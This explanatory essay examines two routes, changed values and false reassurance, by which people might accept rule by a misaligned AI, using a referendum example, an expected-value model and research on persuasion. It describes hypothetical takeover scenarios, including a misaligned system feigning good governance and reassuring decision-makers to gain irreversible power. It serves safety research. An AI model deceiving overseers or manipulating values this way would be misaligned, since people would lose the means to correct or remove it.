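# Changed Values and False Reassurance: Two Ways People Could Come to Accept Rule by Misaligned AI

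## Why people might accept AI rule without being forced

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over society and people lose the ability to direct their own future. People usually picture a system that escapes its makers, secretly gathers resources and overpowers anyone who resists. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala complained that most discussion followed some version of that script. People could also hand over power and be content with the result, at least for a while.

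*AI rule* means that AI systems hold decisive power over society. The *handover* is the decision, or more likely the long series of decisions, by which people transfer that power to them. *Acquiescence* means not resisting AI rule while resistance is still possible. People may acquiesce because they approve of the arrangement, trust the systems, or have given up.

AI rule is not bad by definition, but it is worrying if the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with the values people held before it influenced them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a machine built to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to supply. The machine would succeed by the preferences people have afterwards, which is why the definition refers to their earlier values.

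Governments and researchers more often speak of "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase for AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and includes cases where people cede control passively. This can happen without a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can keep meaningful agency without supervising every machine, provided their institutions still let them challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. The concern becomes existential when people permanently lose the means to revise them.

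### A vote with no way back

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether an AI system should run its budget, power grid and police. The system has given good advice on all three for years, but it is misaligned, and the voters do not know this. If they vote yes, there will be no practical way to reverse the decision, because the officials and engineers who knew the work will leave, and any government that tried to take back control would have to send the police against the system that commands them.

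Ruth votes yes. Ten years ago she would have voted no, because she thought people should govern themselves even when they do it badly. She no longer thinks so, and would now prefer AI rule even if human ministers did the job equally well.

Martin also votes yes. He has always wanted low crime, reliable electricity and a government that serves its people, and he still does. He mistakenly believes the system is safe and shares those aims.

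Ruth is an example of *changed values*, in which people come to want AI rule for its own sake, or to accept outcomes they would earlier have rejected. Martin is an example of *false reassurance*, in which people keep their values but wrongly come to believe that a misaligned AI is safe. Both vote yes, because a person weighing the expected value of a choice can move from no to yes by changing either how likely they think the outcomes are or how much they value them.

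*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes power passing to AI through a series of small decisions, each of which looks sensible because it saves time or money. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have, and a military automates because it would lose if it didn't. Eventually nobody can remove the systems from markets and infrastructure without risking collapse, much as nobody can switch off a national power grid without immense damage. Something like this is more likely than a single referendum, with someone like Ruth or Martin agreeing to many much smaller changes.

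People today are uneasy about AI in government. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment, gave participants scenarios in which human officials handled government tasks either alone or with the help of AI. Perceived loss of control averaged 4.14 on a seven-point scale when humans worked alone, and 5.43 when the scenario made the government's dependence on AI plain. People felt less in control even when AI did only routine tasks and brought tangible benefits. Feelings reported in a survey may not predict votes, but these results suggest that people who understand what they are giving up don't start out indifferent. For Ruth and Martin to accept AI rule, something would have to overcome that unease.

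### What consent offers that force does not

A misaligned AI that took control of a country's budget, power grid and police against the country's will would have to defeat the people who run them, then operate them among a population that wants them back. It would also have to prepare without being noticed. Sotala points out that an AI whose developers want it confined must gather resources either under constant supervision or while evading them, whereas an AI whose owners have put it in charge of a major corporation already has the corporation's resources.

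Formal permission may not be necessary. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a confined AI that only gives advice, but whose reputation grows until people follow its advice automatically. Bureaucrats already follow procedure strictly so that nobody can blame them for mistakes, and following a trusted machine would protect them even better.

A misaligned AI may not need to win over a whole population. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that such an AI wins once it has neutralised its opposition, because delay then works in its favour. He describes that opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" with blogs. If the safety method used to build the AI is defective, the AI has to convince the people in power that the method worked and that those demanding more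 safeguards are paranoid. Plenty of high-status humans will presumably be saying this already, so the AI need only support them. This is an early and unusually clear description of false reassurance, although the people being reassured are a few decision-makers rather than an electorate.

Misaligned AIs could persuade people by being useful to them, without anything like a sales pitch. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a capable AI will usually be in people's own interest, so the hard part is noticing when something is wrong. For example, a finance minister who ignores a system with ten years of good forecasts will, in most years, do worse than one who listens to it.

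A misaligned system might not wait for consent. Winning consent takes time, and Sotala notes that if a rival AI might move first, even a poor chance of success now can be better than a good one later. Persuasion may also be difficult. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was a current model, found no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. Only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite all the money spent on trying to persuade them. The essay also argues that evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people, because ancestors whom any stranger could manipulate would have fared badly. It estimates that the threat from persuasion, considered separately from the alignment problem, is perhaps a tenth the size of the threat from more standard alignment failures, though about a quarter of those failures might have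 a significant society-wide persuasion component.

The essay did take companionship seriously. Friends and partners probably change people's views much more than advertisements do, but a human persuader can spend only so many hours with one person. AI companions and assistants remove that limit. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found some users who addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. However, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderately or severely disempowering received more approval than the baseline. This is far from giving AI control of a police force,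 but it does mean that a developer who trains AI on user approval cannot count on users to object to being disempowered.

### When it is already too late

The *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, even if nothing visibly bad has happened yet. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that this is the date that matters, and that it may fall well before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it, other groups are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down. In a third, no AI is very capable except at persuasion, and public debate has become so tribal that governments can't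 be persuaded to take the risk seriously.

There is at least a loose historical parallel. Kokotajlo observes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and that non-Europeans could by then do little to change who would dominate the world. But world economic output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth accelerated only around 1850, so anyone watching output for a sign of the change would have been about 150 years late. He rightly warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since a single case chosen because it fits can show only that such a delay is possible.

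In the country with the referendum, the point of no return may come before or after polling day. If campaigners for a no vote could not get a hearing in the year before, the chance to stop the AI had already gone. If the grid engineers stay on for five years and could still run the grid by hand, some of that chance remains. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over years, in which case any single date is an approximation. Either way, the lights would be on and the police would be answering calls the morning after the vote, because a patient misaligned system has good reason to govern well while people could still stop it.

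Martin won't notice the moment because he has no reason to look for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as one kind of "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system because they strongly trust its decisions and nothing obliges them to check.

Ruth's case is stranger. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people don't notice cultural change driven by AI because they judge their culture by preferences that the culture itself has formed. They experience the change as a change in what they want, so they never feel the loss that might make them resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an extreme form, in which machine-made culture reliably overrides human judgment and values, and people only passively consume it. The argument in *Memetic Capture* explains well why Ruth might feel nothing, but it goes too far if it means that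 nobody could notice. A sister who never changed her mind might find the difference in Ruth obvious.

### Where the two routes come from

No early work seems to compare changed values and false reassurance as reasons a society might accept AI rule. The contrast draws on several literatures, most of them about other questions.

The nearest early precedent is Sotala's 2016 list of reasons why developers might voluntarily release a confined AI. A designer might, on ethical or philosophical grounds, come to see the AI as something like a child that deserves to act for itself. Developers might also be confident that the AI is safe, for example because they believe, correctly or not, that it shares human values. The other reasons include economic pressure and desperation. Ruth's reason and Martin's are therefore both on the list, but as reasons for a handful of developers deciding about one machine,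 and Sotala does not ask whether the AI helped produce them.

In 2018, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, took up that question and distinguished two problems. In the first, well-meaning AI corrupts human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and on "adversarial examples", inputs found by searching for ones that produce a wrong answer. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. AI could give people new powers faster than they develop morally, or offer pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot refuse. A system sincerely trying to find out what people most want might in effect be searching for inputs that make their judgment fail.

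Dai's other problem is deliberate corruption, in a world where many AIs serve different masters or none and each gains by changing other people's values to suit its own ends. He thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the new values, while defenders have to tell manipulation apart from useful information, a difference nobody knows how to specify. Cutting off all outside contact would work, but it would also end the conversations through which people improve their values. One objection at the time was that humans, unlike image classifiers, can check a gut reaction against explicit reasoning. Dai agreed that this offers some protection, but expected it to fail under heavier pressure, since intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction.

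Dai distinguishes between an accidental problem and an intentional one, and both are mainly about values. Ruth could be a victim of either, but Martin fits neither because his values never changed.

Kokotajlo's work dealt more fully with beliefs. In October 2020, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a running list that Dai began and Kokotajlo had joined as coauthor, gained an entry on persuasion tools causing a "massive deterioration of collective epistemology", meaning a society's shared ability to work out what is true. The following month, Kokotajlo (2020) discussed the idea at length and with less alarm in the essay *Persuasion Tools*. The tools range from software that tests and targets propaganda, through news feeds and chatbots, to a "coach" that reads a conversation and tells its user what to say next. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, so collective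 judgment would get worse, but not massively. He put only a 5% chance on the problem mattering more than AI alignment. But he worried that even a modest decline would make a society worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including AI safety. The essay does not separate the two routes, and the same tools could be used to convince Martin of a false safety record or to convert Ruth to a new ideology.

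Official reports have since discussed both motives. The 2025 safety report includes misplaced trust in its passive scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some people might direct an AI to undermine human control because they think less human control is desirable, or might remove its restrictions on ethical grounds after growing attached to it. The 2026 report describes how common such motives are as highly uncertain, and its examples are of individuals acting against everyone else's wishes, whereas Ruth is part of a majority.

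Sharma and colleagues separate belief from value most clearly, because they needed definitions they could apply to chat transcripts. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade this person that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might understand what the forest is but come under unconscious pressure to adopt the view that economic needs should override protecting it. In a third case, the person keeps their beliefs and values but lets an AI write a public comment that fails to express them. These cases involve one user and one chatbot, with no transfer of power, but the first two also describe what happens in the referendum example. Martin is like the person misled about the land, and Ruth is like the person pressed into a new view of what matters.

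## How a changed belief and a changed value lead to the same choice

A small expected-value model makes the difference between Ruth and Martin precise. Suppose they began as identical voters who valued continued human rule at 60, rule by an aligned AI (one whose goals fit their values) at 100, and rule by a misaligned AI at 0. These numbers are invented, and only their relative spacing matters, so doubling all three or adding ten to each would not change how either of them votes.

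Let p be the voter's probability that the AI is aligned. The expected value of AI rule is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the voter thinks each one is:

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0 = 100p

A voter accepts AI rule if 100p is more than 60, that is, if p is more than 0.6. Both voters started at p = 0.3. AI rule was then worth 30 to them, half as much as human rule, so they would have refused it.

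False reassurance raises Martin's p from 0.3 to 0.79. AI rule is now worth 0.79 × 100 = 79 to him, so he accepts. He would hate living under a misaligned AI as much as before, but he now thinks that outcome is unlikely.

Ruth's p stays at 0.3, so she still thinks the AI is probably misaligned by her old values. But she no longer minds much, and now values misaligned AI rule at 70 instead of 0. AI rule is therefore worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 to her, which is again 79.

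The two voters make the same choice and prefer it by the same 19-point margin. Both would still vote for the AI if reforms raised the value of human rule to 75, and both would switch back if it rose to 80. An observer who sees only votes and strength of support therefore can't tell them apart. Votes can also hide a change that is still under way, since a voter whose p has climbed from 0.3 to 0.55 still votes no. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) makes the same point about experiments on AI advice, where people can keep their original answer while becoming much less sure of it.

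Martin's vote depends entirely on the probability p, whereas Ruth would vote yes at any value of p. If misaligned AI rule is worth M to a voter, they start to accept when p reaches (60 − M) ÷ (100 − M). This threshold is 0.6 when M is 0, 0.2 when M is 50, and zero when M is 60. If M is above 60, the voter votes yes however low p is.

### The disclosure test

This suggests a way to define the routes by more than their history. The *disclosure test* is whether people would still accept AI rule if they learned that the AI is misaligned. In the model, learning this sets p to 0 and changes nothing else.

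| Voter | p | Value of misaligned AI rule | Value of AI rule before disclosure | Value of AI rule after disclosure | Vote after disclosure (human rule = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 0 | No |
| False reassurance (Martin) | 0.79 | 0 | 79 | 0 | No |
| Changed values (Ruth) | 0.3 | 70 | 79 | 70 | Yes |

The test is a thought experiment in which Martin learns the truth and fully believes it. A real announcement would be a much weaker test. If a leaked safety report only partly persuaded him and his p fell to 0.65, AI rule would still be worth 65 to him and he would still vote yes, but that wouldn't show that his values had changed. The test also classifies some voters awkwardly. For example, a voter whose valuation of misaligned AI rule has risen only to 50 accepts at p = 0.3 but would refuse after disclosure.

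The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between "doxastic" preference change, in which new beliefs alter what a person prefers, and "valuational" change, in which the person's basic evaluations alter. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities may well stop if they cease to believe that fluoride works. But a person can tire of a favourite mustard and start to like another brand better without learning anything new about either.

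Some economists have doubted that changed values are needed to explain changed choices. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, could explain apparent changes of taste, including addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. For example, someone who stops wearing last year's jacket may still want social distinction, which the jacket no longer provides. If every apparent change of taste worked this way, Ruth's case would be the same kind as Martin's. She would always have wanted something deeper, perhaps a well-ordered society, and would only have come to believe that AI rule provides it.

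The encyclopedia gives several reasons to resist this. Children outgrow their favourite activities, and appetites shift with blood sugar and hormones. It would be odd to insist that only beliefs had changed in these cases. Formal models of belief-driven change also work under fairly strict constraints, so they may not be able to represent every change of preference. But the disclosure test would still work even if Stigler and Becker were right, because it depends only on the belief that the AI is aligned. If Ruth had merely learned something new about well-ordered societies, she would still vote yes after learning that the AI is misaligned, while Martin would still vote no.

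### The same division in the economics of persuasion

Economists have used a version of this distinction to study advertising, election campaigns and charity appeals. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of the field evidence, sorts models of persuasion into two groups. In belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what the audience believes. The audience may be rational, or may forget things, count repeated information twice or overlook the sender's motives. In preference-based models, the message changes behaviour independently of beliefs, for example by making an advertised product more enjoyable to own.

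In most belief-based models, persuasion works better on people who are less certain to begin with. In the referendum, for example, Martin starts at p = 0.3, so his odds that the AI is aligned are 3 to 7. He might then see evidence, such as a decade of excellent advice, that he thinks an aligned AI would be nine times as likely to produce as a misaligned one. If he is rational, he multiplies his odds by nine, which gives 27 to 7, or p = 0.79. A neighbour who was almost sure that the AI was misaligned, at p = 0.01, would reach only 0.08 on the same evidence.

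In models with rational audiences, a message also has more effect when it comes from a credible sender. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study of newspaper endorsements in the 2000 US presidential election. The Denver Post's surprise endorsement of Al Gore won over an estimated 6.5% of the people not already persuaded, while the New York Times's expected endorsement won over about 2%. By the same logic, praise from a known critic of the AI should persuade Martin more than praise from its manufacturer.

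But people do not always discount biased sources as much as they should. In a laboratory experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, participants guessed how many coins were in a distant jar with the help of advisers who could see it up close. When the experimenters paid the advisers for high guesses instead of accurate ones, the participants' guesses rose by 28%, although everybody knew about the payments. Similarly, in stock-market data, small investors took "buy" recommendations at face value even when the analysts' firms also did investment banking for the company, while large institutional investors ignored those recommendations.

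Martin may be falsely reassured. His arithmetic is correct, but the "nine times" is wrong if a misaligned system would also give excellent advice for ten years in order to win the referendum. In that case the record is about equally likely whether or not the system is misaligned, and his p should have stayed at 0.3.

The best-known attempt to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart is Ackerberg (2001), *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*. Ackerberg reasoned that an advertisement that informs people about a product should mainly affect those who have never tried it, since the others already know what it is like, while one that gives the product prestige should affect both groups. He matched households' supermarket purchases of a new yogurt brand, Yoplait 150, with the television advertisements they had seen. One more advertisement a week had the same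 effect as a ten-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yogurt. The effect on households that had bought it was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ackerberg concluded that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people.

The study was not an experiment, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) point out in the working-paper version of *Persuasion* that its results would be misleading if the advertiser had chosen programmes whose viewers were especially likely to buy yogurt. The reasoning still applies, though. Eating the yogurt is a kind of disclosure test, because people learn the facts and no longer rely on what the advertisement led them to believe. Shoppers can run that test for the price of a pot and go back to their old brand the next week, which the voters in the referendum can't do.

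When people can't easily learn the facts themselves, experts' choices may show what an informed person would do. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, compared shoppers' purchases of national brands with their purchases of physically equivalent store brands. On the website of the pharmacy chain CVS, a hundred Bayer aspirin tablets cost $6.29, while a hundred CVS tablets with the same dose and active ingredient cost $1.99. The average consumer bought the national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, but pharmacists did so only 9% of the time. After adjusting for income, where people shopped and other differences, households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand. Many customers therefore pay extra for headache pills because of a belief they would give up if they knew more.

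Food was different. Chefs bought more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people, but across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only about 2% on average. Most of the loyalty to food brands would apparently remain after disclosure. This doesn't mean advertising has changed anyone's values, since the branded food may taste better. Passing the test shows that a choice doesn't depend on a particular mistake, but not where the preference came from.

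Bronnenberg and colleagues also note that if believing Bayer works better makes it work better, as placebo research suggests it might, then informing customers changes how much the pills help them. The referendum model has a similar problem, because its disclosure test assumes that learning the truth about the AI changes the voter's p but not their values.

The category of changed values is narrower than the preference-based category in economics. DellaVigna and Gentzkow acknowledge that they use the term loosely, because their category includes anything that works independently of belief. In one experiment they review, a South African lender varied the letters it sent to past customers. Adding a photograph of an attractive woman increased loan applications about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points, but it is implausible that the photograph changed the customers'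 outlook on debt. In another experiment, fundraisers warned some households a day before they called. Between 10% and 25% fewer people were at home, and giving fell by 30% when the notice included a "do not disturb" box to tick. Many donors had evidently been giving to avoid awkwardness at the door. A voter who accepted the AI for that sort of reason would not fit the case of either Ruth or Martin.

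### Who loses, and by whose standard

DellaVigna and Gentzkow think the distinction matters because the two kinds of model have different implications for welfare and policy. In a simple belief-based model with one rational listener, persuasion can't leave the listener worse off, and more information and more competition among its suppliers will often help. DellaVigna and Gentzkow consider the effects on welfare harder to judge when listeners are not fully rational, or when persuasion works through emotion or a change in preferences.

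The guarantee for rational listeners holds only on average. If Martin's 0.79 were well founded, AI rule would turn out well in 79 of every 100 such referendums, and he would just have been unlucky to be in one of the others. If it rests on a record that any patient misaligned system could produce, the guarantee doesn't apply to him. In both cases his loss is easy to state. The AI in the referendum is misaligned, so he gives up an outcome worth 60 to him for one worth 0, and he would have agreed with those valuations both before and after the vote.

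Ruth gave up 60 and got 70 by her present values, but by the values she held ten years ago, she gave up 60 and got nothing. More information wouldn't settle which figure is right, because she could know everything about the AI and still have to choose between the two sets of values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person has a different reward function, or way of scoring outcomes, in each "cognitive state", and the AI's actions can move the person between states. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to all of the person's possible reward functions. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more.

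A cognitive state in this model includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so both Martin and Ruth would count as people whose reward functions had changed. Carroll and colleagues concede that this is an odd way to describe someone who has only changed their mind about the facts, and they think modeling beliefs separately is important. They combine beliefs and preferences because current techniques for learning what people want from their feedback can't reliably distinguish them. One remedy they mention is to score outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that an AI gains nothing by deceiving them. That would be enough for Martin, since with correct beliefs he scores AI rule at 0 and human rule at 60.

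It would not be enough for Ruth, and Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any formula would be. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them. Most people would probably side with the Bob who never saw the conspiracy theories and the Diana who has exercised, yet the two examples are mathematically identical. Similarly, a rise in valuation from 0 to 70, like Ruth's, could occur in someone an AI has corrupted or in someone who has outgrown a prejudice, and the arithmetic would be the same.

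## Cases that fit neither route cleanly

The disclosure test separates Ruth from Martin because each changed in only one way. Other voters in the same referendum could have changed in ways that the test would misclassify or that fit neither route.

Joan campaigns for a yes vote. She has a poster in her window and tells her neighbours she wants the AI to govern. But she wants this only because she thinks the system is safe and will keep the hospitals running, and she would take the poster down if she learned that the AI was misaligned. Despite her enthusiasm, this is a case of false reassurance, because AI rule isn't a *final value* for her, meaning something she wants for its own sake.

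*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers: passing urges, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Joan's wish for AI rule is a practical goal, and people readily swap one means for another when pursuing such goals. But her wish could become a commitment tied to identity. If she comes to think of herself as a supporter of the AI, she will have a reason to support it that doesn't depend on whether it is safe.

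Frank has lost respect for human government, and its value to him has fallen from 60 to 20. He still puts the probability that the AI is aligned at 0.3 and still values misaligned AI rule at 0. AI rule therefore has an expected value of 30 to him, compared with 20 for human government, so he votes yes. If he learned that the AI was misaligned, the value of AI rule to him would fall to 0, below the 20 for human government, and he would vote no.

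The test therefore puts Frank with Martin, although Frank never thought the AI was safe. It would detect his change only if human rule had come to have negative value for him, so that he preferred even a misaligned AI to human ministers. If Frank once valued self-government for its own sake and no longer does, his values have changed and the test has missed it. If he still values it but wrongly believes that the ministers take bribes, only a belief has changed, and it isn't false reassurance either because it is about the ministers. Telling him the truth about both the ministers and the AI would show whether his values or only his beliefs had changed.

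Hannah has come to believe that AIs are conscious and have a right to govern. These are separate claims. Most people think cats are conscious but don't think they have a right to govern. Suppose Hannah has always thought the most capable person should rule, and her only new belief is that the AI is a person. She would still vote yes after learning that its goals conflict with hers, because she thinks a rightful ruler may disagree with its subjects. The test would then indicate that her values had changed, when only a factual belief had. But if she has long thought AIs are conscious and has only now concluded that this entitles them to power, her values have changed.

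According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some philosophers think much moral disagreement stems from disagreement about non-moral facts in this way. Hannah's case is awkward because there is no agreed method for establishing whether an AI is conscious. An engineer might one day show her that the AI is misaligned, but it is much less clear who could show her that it isn't conscious.

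### Resignation

Victor still values human rule at 60, dreads misaligned AI and doubts this AI is safe. He stays home on polling day because he thinks AI rule is coming whatever he does.

The model needs two more numbers to describe Victor. Let q be the chance that resistance would preserve human rule, and c the burden of resisting. If he gives in, he gets AI rule, which is worth 30 to him. If he resists, he gets human rule, worth 60, with probability q and AI rule otherwise, minus c in either case. Resisting is worthwhile only if 30q is more than c. If c is 3, q has to be above 0.1, but Victor puts it at 0.02.

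Learning that the AI is misaligned would lower the value of AI rule to 0, and resistance would then be worthwhile if 60q were more than 3, that is, if q were above 0.05. Victor would still stay at home. Taken literally, the test would class him with Ruth, yet he would accept human rule at once if anyone could offer it. Resignation is a third reason for acquiescence, separate from both routes. It may well rest on a false belief, but the belief is about whether resistance can succeed. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, since a no campaign has little hope if most of its supporters stay at home.

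The political scientist James Scott drew a similar distinction in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) between two versions of "false consciousness", the idea that subordinate people misperceive their own position. In the thick version, a ruling ideology leads them to believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, it only convinces them that the social order is natural and inevitable. As Scott put it, "The thick theory claims consent; the thin theory settles for resignation." Ruth's case resembles the thick version and Victor's the thin one. Martin's matches neither, because he has the same values as before and thinks he has a real choice.

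Scott thought both versions were mostly wrong about slavery, serfdom and untouchability. He argued that subordinate people could imagine the social order reversed, and that slaves and peasants rebelled often, although they almost always lost. If anything, they overestimated their chances. Their everyday compliance was largely an act, put on out of prudence. Some of the people who praise the AI in public may also be pretending, because it commands the police. Scott did accept that subordinates could come to believe in the social order if they expected to rise in it, or if they had nowhere left to talk freely.

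The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power*, first published in 1974, that getting people to want what you want them to want may be the supreme exercise of power. He wrote that people may accept their place because they can't imagine an alternative, think the arrangement is natural and unchangeable, or value it as divinely ordained and beneficial. In the 2005 edition, he replied to Scott that evidence from openly brutal societies, where pretence is easy to explain, doesn't show that consent and resignation are rare elsewhere. The same person can also pretend to comply and half believe in what they are pretending to accept.

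Lukes's idea of power includes shaping what people perceive and believe as well as what they want. He would probably count Ruth, Martin and Victor as examples of the same kind of power, provided the AI's power over them works against their interests. His idea is useful for asking who gains from their acquiescence, but not for working out what would have to change for them to stop acquiescing.

The philosopher Jon Elster described a process in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that could occur in someone like Victor. He called it *adaptive preference formation*, an unconscious adjustment of wants to what seems possible. His example was the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox may falsely believe that the grapes are sour, or he may just stop wanting them, which involves no mistake about the grapes. After some years of thinking human rule unattainable, Victor might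 decide that it was never worth much, and its value to him might drop from 60 to 20. He would then be in Frank's position without anyone having argued him into it.

Elster doubted that rulers could bring about such states deliberately, because he thought the attempt would defeat itself. Lukes saw no reason why manipulation couldn't produce them, and added that power can shape desires without anyone intending it to. Lukes's view is more convincing, at least in Victor's case. An AI would only have to lower q by making its own rule look inevitable, and Victor would then adjust his own desires.

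Lukes also cites the economist Amartya Sen's example of a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. The figures show how much people's reports can differ from their circumstances, but not why. The widows may have cared less about their own health, misjudged it, or seen no use in complaining.

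### If a changed value can be a false belief

Ruth used to think people should govern themselves, and now thinks AI should govern them. If such claims can be true or false, she may simply have acquired a false belief, in which case she and Martin seem to have made the same sort of mistake.

Philosophers disagree about whether they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral realists think that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims do something else, such as express attitudes. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but think that none of them is true. A realist could therefore say that Ruth has replaced a true belief with a false one, or the reverse. A non-cognitivist would say that her attitude has changed and that she need not have a false belief to correct.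 An error theorist would say that she has replaced one false belief with another.

Even realism doesn't settle how her vote changed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes what the philosopher Michael Smith called "the moral problem", a tension between three plausible claims: moral judgments express beliefs, they motivate people, and motivation requires a desire, which is different from a belief. Perhaps Ruth has always wanted to do whatever is right and has only changed her mind about what that is. Then nothing she ultimately wants has changed, and she looks more like Joan. Or perhaps she has stopped caring about self-government, which is a change of desire whatever she believes.

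The two routes stay separate if false reassurance covers only beliefs about the AI, such as what its goals are and what it would do with power. Someone who knew everything about the AI could correct Martin's mistake, but nothing they told Ruth about it would change her vote. Even if she is morally mistaken, her mistake isn't about the AI. Moral realism matters more to whether Ruth has changed for the better or for the worse. It implies that this question has an answer, but realists disagree about which moral claims are true.

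### What "aligned" means once people have changed

Martin tells a friend that the AI shares people's aims, which is false on polling day. Suppose that over the next ten years the AI teaches everyone, Martin included, to want what it is trying to bring about. If "aligned" means matching the values people have at the time, Martin's claim has become true even though the AI hasn't changed.

Defining misalignment by people's earlier values prevents this and makes the disclosure test clearer. If someone tells Ruth that the AI's goals conflict with the values she held ten years ago, she can reply that her current values conflict with them too.

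*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three difficulties in saying what an AI should be aligned to: deciding what the target ought to be, finding out what people actually want and what actions will lead to, and coping with a target that changes over time. In Martin's country, the AI is changing the target. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose values count when this happens and find faults in all of them. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to the diet. Alice would end up content, in a way that would horrify her earlier self. Judging the assistant by her final values would leave it free to change them.

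People's earlier values are a safer standard, but not a neutral one. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man wants while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Similarly, an AI introduced into a slave-owning society would count as misaligned under the definition if it tried to end slavery. Calling an AI misaligned in this sense therefore means only that it conflicts with what people valued before, and a separate argument is needed to show that those values were worth keeping.

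One alternative is to use the values people would have developed without the AI. This allows for ordinary moral growth but excludes any improvement the AI might add. Nobody can observe what Ruth would have thought after ten years without it, either. Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test, under which an AI may act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would like at least as much as inaction. Under Ruth's earlier values, misaligned AI rule scores 0 and human rule scores 60, so the handover fails the test, however pleased she would be afterwards. When a person's possible selves disagree sharply, the test may allow nothing except inaction. That would be absurd for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people, but it seems reasonable when the decision can't be reversed.

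### Justified trust and real moral change

People can have good reasons to trust an AI or to come to think better of AI rule. Neither the trust nor the change of view should count as a failure just because it leads them to vote for AI rule.

Trust is the easier of the two to assess. It is justified if the voter's evidence would probably have looked different had the AI been misaligned. Martin's evidence fails this test if a patient misaligned system would have given equally good advice. Justified trust can still turn out to be wrong. A voter who backs an aligned AI because she likes its voice hasn't been falsely reassured, but she is right only by luck. Sharma and colleagues point out that relying on someone else's judgment can be appropriate, as when children defer to their parents, and that what matters is whether it distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions.

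Changes in values are harder to judge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contrasts people who learn more about what they want with people whose informed preferences change through drift, choice or transformation. The second group's new preferences are no more rational or informed than their old ones, so critics who want to call only some of these changes legitimate need a standard other than rationality or information.

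Many of them look at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI should follow a shift in someone's moral preferences depends on the mechanism behind the shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common distinction between rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments, and manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness. It notes that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies.

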